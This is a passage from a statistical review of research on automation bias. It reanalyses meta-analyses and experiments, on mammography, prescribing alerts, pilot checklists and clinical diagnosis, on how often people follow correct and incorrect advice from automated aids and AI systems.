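The researchers found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation, with manual work at zero, and again by how well people performed. Systems tied on performance unless the difference between them was statistically significant. The researchers used ranks because the original papers rarely reported effect sizes such as Hedges' g.

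For each experiment, they then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1. Tau is based on whether the two rankings put each pair of conditions in the same order. For example, an experiment might compare three systems and find that people perform significantly better with the most automated one than with the other two, which do not differ. Two of the three pairs are then in the predicted order and the third is a tie, so the version of tau that adjusts for ties is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82.

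Tau is thus not an effect size in the usual sense. In an experiment with only two systems, a significant improvement gives a tau of 1 whether errors fall by 2% or by 50%, while a large but non-significant difference in a small experiment gives a tau of 0. Onnasch and colleagues acknowledge that this coding may have led them to underestimate trends within studies.

Their overall figures are simple averages of the studies' taus. The 95% intervals in the table follow from the t statistics that they report.

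| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Studies | Mean tau | 95% interval | Reported p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 | 0.24 to 0.78 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | −0.69 to 0.02 | 0.031 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation works | 8 | 0.29 | −0.05 to 0.63 | 0.042 |
| Performance on a second task after a breakdown | 3 | 0 | – | – |
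| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 | −0.66 to 0.17 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | −0.66 to 0.07 | 0.049 |

The first result, that more automation improves routine performance, is the firmest. Most studies found this, and one found the opposite. The drawbacks of automation are less certain. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which consider only differences in the predicted direction and so give half the p-value of a two-tailed test. With two-sided intervals, every outcome except routine performance is compatible with no trend.

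The workload result is weaker than reported, because a t statistic of −1.28 from 12 studies corresponds to a one-tailed p of about 0.11, not 0.056. Two studies found that more automation considerably increased workload, six found that it reduced workload, and four found no difference.

Situation awareness means knowing what the system and its surroundings are doing. As automation increased, it fell in five of the 11 studies, rose in two and did not change in the other four.

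### The step from analysis to action

The best-known conclusion of the 2014 meta-analysis is that the danger increases sharply when a system goes from only analysing information to also choosing an action. Onnasch and colleagues looked separately at six studies that compared these two kinds of system. The degree of automation had a correlation of 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. They concluded that people should keep some part in choosing actions wherever failing to take over would have serious consequences.

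The −0.90 seems to rest on only two experiments. The study-by-study results include performance after a breakdown for just two of the six: Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), with a tau of −1, and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), with −0.82. Two of the researchers behind the meta-analysis also worked on both experiments. The meta-analysis team looked for this pattern after seeing the main results. The idea is plausible, because someone who still has to choose an action has a reason to keep up with the situation, but it needs more independent evidence.

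In a reply to the automation researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can foresee. For such settings, they prefer to develop design principles from observation. If they are right, adding more student experiments to the 18 would not help much, since the trend might not carry over to a nuclear control room at all. The meta-analysis is weak evidence against this objection, because students were the participants in all but four of its studies and only three studies tested experts in a realistic simulation.

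### Experts, training and instructions

Onnasch and colleagues saw no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but with three studies of experts they could have detected only a very large difference. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the usual authority on this point, concluded that automation bias occurs in experts as well as novices and in teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. It also found that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

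In their integrative review, they examined the cognitive processes in a range of experiments and built a theory to explain them. They did not pool the results, so the review contains no estimate of how much less biased experts are than novices, or how many errors a given kind of training prevents.

A few experiments in which experts followed wrong advice are enough to show that expertise does not make people immune to automation bias, but not that experts and novices are equally susceptible. In Goddard's clinical review, less experienced users tended to accept wrong advice more often. Similarly, training may reduce errors without eliminating them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that experiencing automation failures during training changed how people used the automation. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis included such training, so the pooled results cannot show whether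 it would weaken the lumberjack effect.

The evidence on instructions is a little more direct. Students in Skitka's flight simulation followed wrong advice despite a warning. Wickens and Dixon included only studies whose participants knew that the aid made errors, and people still did worse with the least reliable aids than with no aid. Telling people that an aid is imperfect is evidently not enough, though how much it helps is unclear.

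### Breakdowns and wrong advice

Onnasch and colleagues measured performance after the automation had failed completely and people had to do its task by hand. In that situation, the operator usually knows that the machine has stopped, whereas an operator who follows wrong advice because of automation bias does not know that anything is wrong. Poor performance after a complete failure may instead come from lost practice or from the time it takes to work out what is going on.

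The meta-analysis counts omission and commission errors as signs of poor situation awareness. It combines them with questionnaires and with tests in which participants answer questions about the current state of the system. If a study used several of these measures, the meta-analysis merged their rankings into one. The mean tau of −0.29 for situation awareness is therefore the closest thing in the meta-analysis to an estimate for automation bias, but it does not show how often people followed wrong advice.

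Wickens and Dixon's synthesis combines the errors in another way. An alarm can miss a real problem, which can lead to an omission error, or raise a false alarm, which can lead to a commission error. Both failures lower the aid's reliability by the same amount, and the regression treats them alike. But an operator might be much better at dismissing false alarms than at noticing problems the alarm missed, or the reverse.

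Experiments can separate automation bias from complacency. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues gave participants a long run of correct advice and then a first failure, which was either incorrect advice or no advice. They treat incorrect advice as a test of automation bias and missing advice as a test of complacency. A meta-analysis of experiments that use this design and add an unaided group working on the same cases could produce an estimate to compare with the clinical one.

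More recent syntheses have not necessarily moved in that direction. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) pooled studies of partially automated cars to examine how hard drivers work, where they look, and whether they take up other activities. Drivers who look away from the road more often may well miss more of the car's errors, but these outcomes do not measure how many errors drivers miss.

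### The engine checklist simulation

The syntheses give no figure for wrong advice, so writers often turn to single experiments. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) describes one of the most striking, a NASA simulation of how crews handle an engine shutdown. Later accounts usually say that 75% of pilots followed a wrong automated checklist, compared with 25% with a paper one. The original abstract gives neither percentage. It reports more cautiously that checklists that encourage crews to rely on the checklist's indication of the system's state, rather than on the system itself, will discourage them from gathering information and may lead to dangerous errors.

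The sample was probably tiny. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes an experiment in the same research programme, in which twelve crews from one airline flew a routine trip of four short flights in a simulator. The experiment compared a paper checklist with two electronic ones, one that required the crew to acknowledge each completed item and one that marked items as complete automatically. If the engine result comes from these crews and they were divided evenly, four crews used each checklist, and the famous percentages represent three crews out of four and one out of four.

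The risk ratio would then be 3.0, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 18. If the type of checklist made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. The comparison is also between two kinds of checklist, so it has no strictly unaided baseline.

Mosier and colleagues compared crews who worked from a checklist with crews who performed the steps from memory, and concluded that working from memory, like automation, could discourage information gathering. An experienced crew may skip a check because a machine appears to have done it, or because they have done the procedure so often that they no longer stop to think.

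## Meta-analyses and reviews of AI-assisted decisions

A much larger synthesis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers newer AI systems. It combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments to find out when people and AI do better together than apart. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Most of the loss seems to come from people overriding correct AI advice, which is the opposite of automation bias.

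### Performance alone and together

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They found 5,126 papers and kept 74. Each had to report an original experiment and give the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Tasks included classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. Participants included doctors, students and crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, the arrangement in which automation bias arises.

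The researchers compared the human–AI combination with whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI (human–AI synergy), and with the person alone (human augmentation). In both comparisons, a positive Hedges' g means that the combination did better.

| Comparison | Experiments | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy | AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
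| Synergy | Person better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy | Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy | Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Augmentation | All | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Augmentation | AI better alone | 0.74 | 0.63 to 0.85 |

AI did help people, with an effect conventionally considered medium to large. But on the performance measures the researchers used, the human and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. This average synergy effect does not depend on any one experiment or paper, since it stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when each was left out in turn.

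The comparison is slightly biased against the combination because the baseline is whichever partner had the higher average. When the two averages are close, that partner may be ahead by chance, which tends to make the baseline look slightly better than it is.

In decision tasks, participants chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as text or an image. The difference between the two task types is statistically significant, but the gain for creation tasks is not, because it is based on only 34 effect sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks suit human-AI combinations because an AI can fill in the routine parts. The creation-task results are less relevant to automation bias, since an open-ended task often has no single right answer for the AI to get wrong.

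It made a large difference whether people or the AI did better alone. In one set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People judged about 55% of the hotel reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. People classified 81% of the birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer.

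Several other factors had no significant effect on synergy or augmentation, including whether the AI explained its answers, whether it stated its confidence, and the type of participant. The division of labour also made no significant difference, but only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance.

### Why negative synergy does not measure automation bias

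The accuracy of a person with an AI depends on how often the AI is right and on what the person does in each case:

team accuracy = P(AI right) × P(final answer right, given AI right) + P(AI wrong) × P(final answer right, given AI wrong)

Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases. When it is right, people give the right final answer 92% of the time, and when it is wrong, they do so 20% of the time. Team accuracy is then

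0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.848

or 84.8%, which is 5.2 points below the AI alone.

If these are yes/no questions, people accepted four out of five of the AI's errors. Those errors add nothing to the 5.2-point gap, because the AI working alone gets the same cases wrong. The gap arises because people lost 7.2 points by overriding correct advice (0.9 × 0.08) and gained only 2 points by catching errors (0.1 × 0.2). If they had followed every piece of advice, they would have scored 90%, the same as the AI, and synergy would have been zero. A team can score lower than the AI only by overriding correct advice, so even total automation bias could not produce such a gap.

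Teams with the same overall score can also show very different amounts of automation bias. In this table, the first team is the one above, and the second is less willing to follow the AI.

| | Right when the AI is right | Right when the AI is wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Person alone | 80% | 60% | 78% |
| First team | 92% | 20% | 84.8% |
| Second team | 88% | 56% | 84.8% |

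Both teams score 5.2 points below the AI and 6.8 points above the person alone, so their results would be identical in a meta-analysis of synergy or augmentation. But when the AI is wrong, the first team errs in 80% of cases, compared with 40% for a person without advice, a risk ratio of 2.0. The second team's risk ratio is 1.1.

Automation bias can cause negative synergy if the person is better than the AI. Someone who is right 95% of the time alone but adopts every answer from an AI that is right 70% of the time loses 25 percentage points of accuracy. However, Vaccaro and colleagues found positive synergy on average in experiments where people were better alone, and negative synergy on average where the AI was better. When a task is scored as right or wrong, a team can do worse than the AI only if the person overrides the AI's correct answers more often than they correct its mistakes.

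The pooled figures from the 106 experiments cannot show how common automation bias was. According to the preprint of the meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), each participant's score was an average over all of that person's trials, which mixes the cases the AI got right with those it got wrong.

### Accuracy with right and wrong advice

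*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) did separate the two kinds of case, though it is not a systematic review. It used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Participants diagnosed skin lesions and growths in the colon, spotted deepfake videos, false headlines and fake hotel reviews, judged whether other reviews were positive, or predicted whether offenders would be arrested again. Its main purpose was to test a different arrangement, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree.

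The researchers compared this tie-break arrangement with people who received AI advice and with people who worked alone. The difference between the two comparisons is the effect of the advice. When the AI was right, the tie-break arrangement did 10.4 percentage points better than advised people and 15.9 points better than unaided people, so correct advice improved performance by about 5.5 points. When the AI was wrong, the arrangement did 11.9 points worse than advised people and 17.2 points worse than unaided people, so wrong advice reduced performance by about 5.3 points.

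That loss of 5.3 points is measured against the unaided baseline, as is the 12-point rise in errors from wrong output in Goddard's four pooled clinical studies. The 5.3-point figure may be somewhat too low because, in three of the ten datasets, the researchers counted AI answers of "unsure" or "undefined" as wrong, and such answers give people little to follow. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the benefit of correct advice outweighed the harm of wrong advice, for a net gain of about 3 points.

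*Beyond AI advice* also gives the rates at which people changed their minds. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When the AI disagreed and was wrong, the person switched to its answer 20% of the time. Signal detection theory, a way of measuring how well people tell two kinds of thing apart, combines these rates into one number:

d′ = z(0.34) − z(0.20) ≈ 0.43

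Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of zero would mean that people followed right and wrong advice equally often. Following 84% of the right advice and 16% of the wrong advice would give a d′ of about 2. People in these datasets were therefore poor at telling right advice from wrong, and they tended to reject both.

Correct advice disagreed with the person's answer in 21% of all cases, and incorrect advice did so in 13%. People did not follow correct advice in about 14% of all cases (0.21 × 0.66) and changed a right answer to follow wrong advice in about 2.6% (0.13 × 0.20). The second type of error corresponds to the negative consultations in Goddard's review, which occurred in 6% to 11% of cases, although the tasks and the accuracy of the aids differed.

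The 2.6% is a rough estimate, because the researchers could observe changes of mind directly in only six datasets and inferred them for the other four by comparing separate groups of people. The figure is also about twice what a loss of 5.3 points on the AI's mistakes would produce. Some people who started with the AI's wrong answer may have corrected it on a second look, which would have reduced the net loss.

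These rates suggest another reason why synergy depends on who is better alone. Let h be the person's accuracy alone, a the AI's accuracy, U the share of correct disagreeing advice that people adopt and F the share of incorrect disagreeing advice. If people never abandon an answer that the AI shares, and the two make their errors independently, then

team accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × (1 − F) + (1 − h) × a × U

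With U at 0.34 and F at 0.20, team accuracy would be 63% in Cabrera's hotel review task, 10 points below the AI, and 81.3% in the bird task, marginally above people alone. The same habits of taking advice produce a large loss in one task and a tiny gain in the other because sticking to one's own answer hurts accuracy only when the AI is usually better. Cabrera's participants did better than this in both tasks, and much better in the bird task, so they were probably also good at judging the advice about birds, as Vaccaro and colleagues suspect.

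### Feedback and learning

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the average of −0.23 arises partly because participants who never find out which answers were right have little chance of learning when to trust the AI. They recorded how each experiment in Vaccaro's 74 papers was set up. Participants typically completed about 30 trials in a single session, without practice or learning the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with outcome feedback, where participants learned the correct answers as they went along.

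The researchers then compared synergy with and without feedback, and made the same comparison among conditions in which the AI explained its answers.

| Conditions | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

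The evidence that feedback matters in general is weak (Bayes factor 2.4, meaning the data are 2.4 times as likely if feedback matters as if it does not). Among conditions with explanations, the evidence is strong (Bayes factor 21). People may need feedback to learn when an AI's explanation is a sign that the AI is right and when it only sounds convincing.

But the evidence is correlational, as Berger and colleagues say. None of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so studies with and without feedback may differ in other ways. Only 24 effect sizes involve both explanations and feedback, and the supplement to a preprint of the reanalysis, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), lists just five such publications. It also reports a standard deviation of about 1.1 for the true synergy effects,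 nearly five times the size of Vaccaro's average. When effects vary this much, a few unusual studies can easily create a difference between groups.

Even if feedback raises synergy, it may not reduce automation bias. In three studies with data for individual trials, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to side with an AI that performed better than they did, provided they had informative signals to learn from. Someone who learns that an AI is usually right may also check it less. If the first team in the earlier example learned to follow every piece of advice, its synergy would rise from −5.2 points to zero, but its acceptance of the AI's errors would rise from 80% to 100%.

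The objection about learning does apply to automation bias in another way. Berger and colleagues cite an argument by Hullman and colleagues that many experiments give participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to identify the right answer. If an experimenter presents an AI as accurate and provides no way to check a particular answer, following the AI may be the best available choice. Lyell and Coiera avoided this problem by including only studies in which participants could verify the automation's output.

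These experiments were also very different from the workplace. According to the coding, all 370 effect sizes come from laboratory or online settings where participants had only one task. But human factors researchers long associated automation bias with people who had to attend to several things at once.

### Explanations

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on average and suggest that researchers give them less attention. That may be reasonable advice for overall performance, but explanations could still increase automation bias by making people more willing to follow both right and wrong advice. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and its explanations raise people's accuracy by 2 points when it is right but lower it by 8 points when it is wrong. The gain and the loss are each 1.6 points of overall accuracy, so they cancel out, and a meta-analysis of overall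 accuracy would show no effect.

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) describe an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues in which 92 radiologists read mammograms with heatmaps, coloured overlays that mark the areas the AI's suggestion was based on. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, they tended to encourage over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists focused on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest of the image.

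*Beyond AI advice* is a broader test, covering 16 conditions in which an AI explained its answers and more than 50,000 decisions. Overall, explanations did not clearly make people better at telling right advice from wrong. Dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer were no more accurate when the advice came with explanations than when they received advice alone.

Whether an explanation helps probably depends on how much easier it makes checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested 731 people on mazes and found that explanations could reduce overreliance, which they attribute to people weighing the effort of checking against its benefits. A simple explanation is worth reading when the task is hard. In a hiring experiment, Cecil and colleagues found that complex explanations added to people's mental load, which made the information harder to process.

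Making people think before they accept an AI's recommendation may prevent more errors than explaining the recommendation does. Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary explanations with designs that required some effort, for example by asking participants for an initial decision before showing the AI's answer, or by making them wait for it. The 199 participants followed fewer incorrect recommendations with these designs than with explanations alone. When the AI was right, the two approaches performed about equally well. Participants preferred the ordinary explanations and trusted them more, so a developer who relied on user ratings would probably choose the less protective design.

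### Counting studies of automation bias

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments published between January 2015 and April 2025, 11 of them in health care. They did not calculate a pooled effect. The experiments had 19,774 participants, but 9,000 of these took part in a single study, in which Horowitz and Kahn asked people to identify aircraft with an AI's help. The smallest study had nine radiologists. The total is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence there is for any particular setting.

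Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. In one, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments on whether to renew teachers' contracts and found that people followed advice when it fitted their stereotypes, which they call selective adherence. Participants were more inclined to dismiss teachers with low scores if the teachers had Moroccan-sounding names. Selten and colleagues, who tested 124 police officers, and Bashkirova and Krpan, who studied mental health diagnoses, also concluded that people mostly accept advice that confirms what they already think.

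If people accept wrong advice only when they already hold the same wrong view, the advice doesn't change their answer, but it may still change what they do. In Southern's ECG experiment, a false computer report barely changed doctors' readings but tripled the share who recommended an invasive procedure. Romeo and Conti doubt that confirmation fully explains why people accept wrong advice. They cite an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which radiologists rated AI advice lower in quality than human advice but relied on it anyway.

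The count of three studies out of 35 can't be used to estimate how often automation bias is absent. Romeo and Conti searched for studies that focused on automation bias or overreliance, so their sample favours researchers who expected to find it. They also excluded conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work. The other 32 studies do not all count as positive findings, because many tested a remedy or a design feature rather than whether the bias occurred.

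The studies also measured different things. The most common measure was agreement with incorrect AI recommendations, which includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. In *Beyond AI advice*, when the AI was wrong and a first person was right, a second person who had never seen the AI's answer still chose the AI's wrong answer 53% of the time, because some cases are hard for both people and AI. Other studies in the review counted how often people changed their answers to match the AI, or how much weight they gave to its advice. Following correct advice also raises these measures, so they reflect reliance in general.

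Romeo and Conti conclude in their review that professional experience is the most important protection against automation bias. In one of the studies they cite, Kücking and colleagues asked 210 nurses and doctors to assess wounds and found that those with better initial diagnoses agreed less often with false AI recommendations. But experts would agree less often even if they were just as easily swayed, because they would make fewer of the same mistakes on their own. Suppose that wrong advice makes both experts and novices abandon 20% of their right answers in a yes/no task. Experts who would be right in 90% of these cases without the advice then agree with the AI in 28% of them, and novices who would be right in 50% agree in 60%. The experts seem far more resistant, even though the advice lowered their accuracy by 18 percentage points and the novices' by only 10.

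The other evidence on expertise is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in synergy or augmentation between types of participant, and *Beyond AI advice* reports that strong and weak performers did not differ systematically in how well they told right advice from wrong. Experience may protect people mainly by giving them more right answers to start with. Knowledge of AI may also matter. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew very little about AI tended to distrust its advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most relied on it appropriately.

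The timing of advice has a clearer effect. Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge whether a defendant was guilty and found that those who saw an AI's assessment before forming their own view were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues found that showing radiologists and cardiologists the AI's opinion first improved their accuracy overall but also made its mistakes more influential. In Vaccaro's data, 236 of the 370 effect sizes come from conditions in which people saw the AI's output while making up their minds, as they often would at work. Participants in those conditions gave no first answer, so researchers cannot count negative consultations.

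## Single experiments and field observations on a common scale

Individual results vary widely around the pooled averages. In single experiments, wrong advice raised the share of wrong decisions by 9 to 60 percentage points, and in one case lowered it. Part of this variation reflects real differences in the effect, and part comes from the choice of comparison condition, as two experiments on mammograms illustrate.

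### Two experiments on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first 10 suggested ratings each radiologist saw were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

The researchers reported the share of correct ratings. Subtracting those figures from 100% gives the error rates in this table.

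| Readers | Wrong ratings after a correct suggestion | Wrong ratings after a wrong suggestion | Difference (points) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20.3% | 80.2% | 59.9 | 4.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 18.7% | 75.2% | 56.5 | 4.0 |
| Very experienced | 17.7% | 54.5% | 36.8 | 3.1 |

These ratios use the correct-advice baseline. The researchers had no figures for radiologists reading without AI, a limitation they acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. If correct suggestions did no harm and the two sets of mammograms were equally difficult, inexperienced readers would have rated at least 20.3% wrongly without AI. The ratio relative to unaided reading would then be at most 4.0. If they had rated half wrongly without AI, it would be 1.6.

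Some of the gap surely reflects harm from the suggestions, because the errors leaned towards them. When the supposed AI proposed too high a category, inexperienced readers scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

A later experiment, *Automation bias in action* (2026), does have an unaided baseline. Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

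On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Their median miss rate rose from 29% to 61%, a risk ratio of 2.1. This is about half the ratio for Dratsch's inexperienced readers, but it measures harm much more directly.

False alarms had the opposite effect. On normal mammograms that the AI had marked as suspicious, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so readers made fewer errors with the wrong advice than without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, describes one such image. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it when working alone, and two did with the AI, even though the AI had marked three areas. Its suspicion scores for those areas were only 10% to 35%, which may have reassured the readers. As Moberg suggested about a similar result, the AI may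 also have marked spots that would never have worried a reader.

In the cases with missed cancers, eye-tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze slightly less often with the AI than without it (0.44 versus 0.47 times per second). This small change seems unlikely to explain the 32-point drop in sensitivity, so some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

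The study had only ten readers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The AI was wrong in almost half the cases, far more often than in ordinary screening. Every reader also did the AI round second, but order alone could explain this pattern only if a second look made experienced readers much worse on the AI's misses and better on its false alarms.

### Missed warnings and false alerts in prescribing

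Lyell and colleagues tested no advice, correct advice and wrong advice in one experiment. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients. Each patient's list included one drug that was clearly dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

For three patients, the students knew that no software was checking their prescriptions. For another three, the software warned them about the dangerous drug. For the last three, it gave no warning about the dangerous drug and raised a false alert about a safe one. The researchers randomly assigned patients to conditions, so differences in difficulty between patients should even out.

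| Error | No software checks | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Risk ratio against no checks | Risk ratio against correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing the dangerous drug (omission) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% | 1.6 | 9.4 |
| Leaving out the safe drug (commission) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% | 8.7 | 12.1 |

Risk ratios calculated from the researchers' reported error rates range from 1.6 to 12.1 within this one experiment, depending on the type of error and the baseline. The researchers also report an overall 86.6% increase in prescribing errors with wrong alerts, but this figure includes errors unrelated to the alerts.

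The omission result is especially informative because the students saw no warning about the dangerous drug in either the first or the third condition. The main difference was that in the third they believed software was checking, and they missed 28.7 percentage points more of the errors. The false alert may have contributed. Every patient had exactly one dangerous drug, so students who had already removed the wrongly flagged drug may have thought they had found it and stopped looking.

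Commission errors rose by 56.9 percentage points, twice the increase in omissions, but the risk ratio for commissions was more than five times the ratio for omissions. The students missed almost half of the dangerous drugs when unaided, so the omission ratio could not have exceeded about 2.0, while the commission ratio could have reached 13.5.

The experimenters told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always consult the drug reference built into the program. But the program made it easier to follow an alert than to override it, because students had to give a reason for overriding. Leaving out a drug may also have seemed safer. The 64.3% might be lower with a different screen design or with practising doctors, and the researchers warn against treating their figures as the rate in real clinics.

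### A deliberately biased model

Wrong advice did less damage in a much larger experiment with qualified clinicians. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

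Participants first assessed two patients without AI, then six with an AI's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Accuracy was 73.0% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points with the standard model and fell by 11.3 percentage points with the biased one (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5).

Errors therefore rose from 27.0% to 38.3%, a risk ratio of 1.4, or 1.6 when compared with the standard model. The baseline makes little difference here because the standard model hardly helped. Showing clinicians an image-based explanation of the biased model's prediction reduced the loss to 9.1 points, but the 2.3-point improvement could easily be due to chance.

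The 11.3-point figure may understate the effect of wrong advice. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the study measured accuracy as the share of all assessments in which the diagnosis was correct. A biased model need not be wrong about all three diseases, and any assessments on which it was right would reduce the measured effect.

### Tumour cells and a threshold

The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues shows how an aid can improve people's estimates on average and still cause harm. With the AI's help, the experts' estimates of the percentage of tumour cells were off by an average of 11.7 points rather than 13.6, and by 12.2 rather than 15.3 under time pressure. In practice, the exact percentage often matters less than whether a sample contains enough tumour cells for a genetic test. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the laboratory may test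 a sample with too few tumour cells and get a falsely negative result.

The researchers therefore counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for one method of DNA sequencing. In 67 of 560 cases, the experts moved their estimates across this threshold to agree with the AI. They went from right to wrong in 38 of these cases and from wrong to right in 29, even though the estimates had become more accurate on average.

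The AI was a working system that detected cells very accurately on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. Experts with more years in the profession relied on the AI somewhat less. These results do not give a risk ratio, which would require the unaided error rate on the images the AI got wrong.

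### Officials, aircraft and weak effects outside medicine

Experiments outside medicine have produced some of the weakest results, but their comparisons differ even more. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who found no automation bias in decisions about teachers' contracts, tested whether people follow an algorithm's prediction more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. If participants adopted wrong advice equally often from both, this comparison would show no effect, however many errors the advice caused. The null result is good evidence that these participants didn't follow the algorithm more readily than the expert, but it doesn't show that they resisted wrong advice.

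Horowitz and Kahn's experiment on identifying aircraft is hard to reduce to one number for a different reason. Participants who knew little about AI distrusted it, while those who knew more relied on it too much. Averaging over all participants partly cancels out these effects, so the overall effect could be weak even if some groups overrelied seriously.

### The experiments in one table

*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) also gives results for correct advice in Tsai's trial, one of the four ECG and drug studies that Goddard and colleagues pooled. When the computer read the ECG correctly, its report raised the residents' accuracy from 53% to 68%. Without the report, the residents were right on 57% of the ECGs that the computer misread, so these were evidently no harder for them than the others.

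The next table compares eight experiments. The risk ratios and all figures with an asterisk are recomputed from published numbers, and the other figures are as reported. The percentages for the engine checklist simulation come from later accounts of it.

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Error | Comparison | Error rate in the comparison condition | Error rate with wrong advice | Difference (points) | Risk ratio |
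|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai: 30 physicians, ECGs | – | Wrong reading | Unaided | 43%* | 52%* | 9* | 1.2 |
| Jabbour and colleagues: 457 clinicians, respiratory failure | 3 of 6 cases (biased model) | Wrong diagnosis | Unaided | 27.0%* | 38.3%* | 11.3 | 1.4 |
| Lyell and colleagues: 120 students, prescribing | 3 of 6 cases | Dangerous drug prescribed | Unaided | 49.1% | 77.8% | 28.7 | 1.6 |
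| The same | 3 of 6 cases | Safe drug left out | Unaided | 7.4% | 64.3% | 56.9 | 8.7 |
| Taib and colleagues: 10 readers, mammograms | 28 of 60 cases | Cancer missed | Unaided | 29%* | 61%* | 32 | 2.1 |
| The same | 28 of 60 cases | False alarm | Unaided | 79%* | 61%* | −18* | 0.8 |
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced radiologists | 12 of 40 cases | Wrong rating | Correct advice | 20.3%* | 80.2%* | 59.9* | 4.0 |
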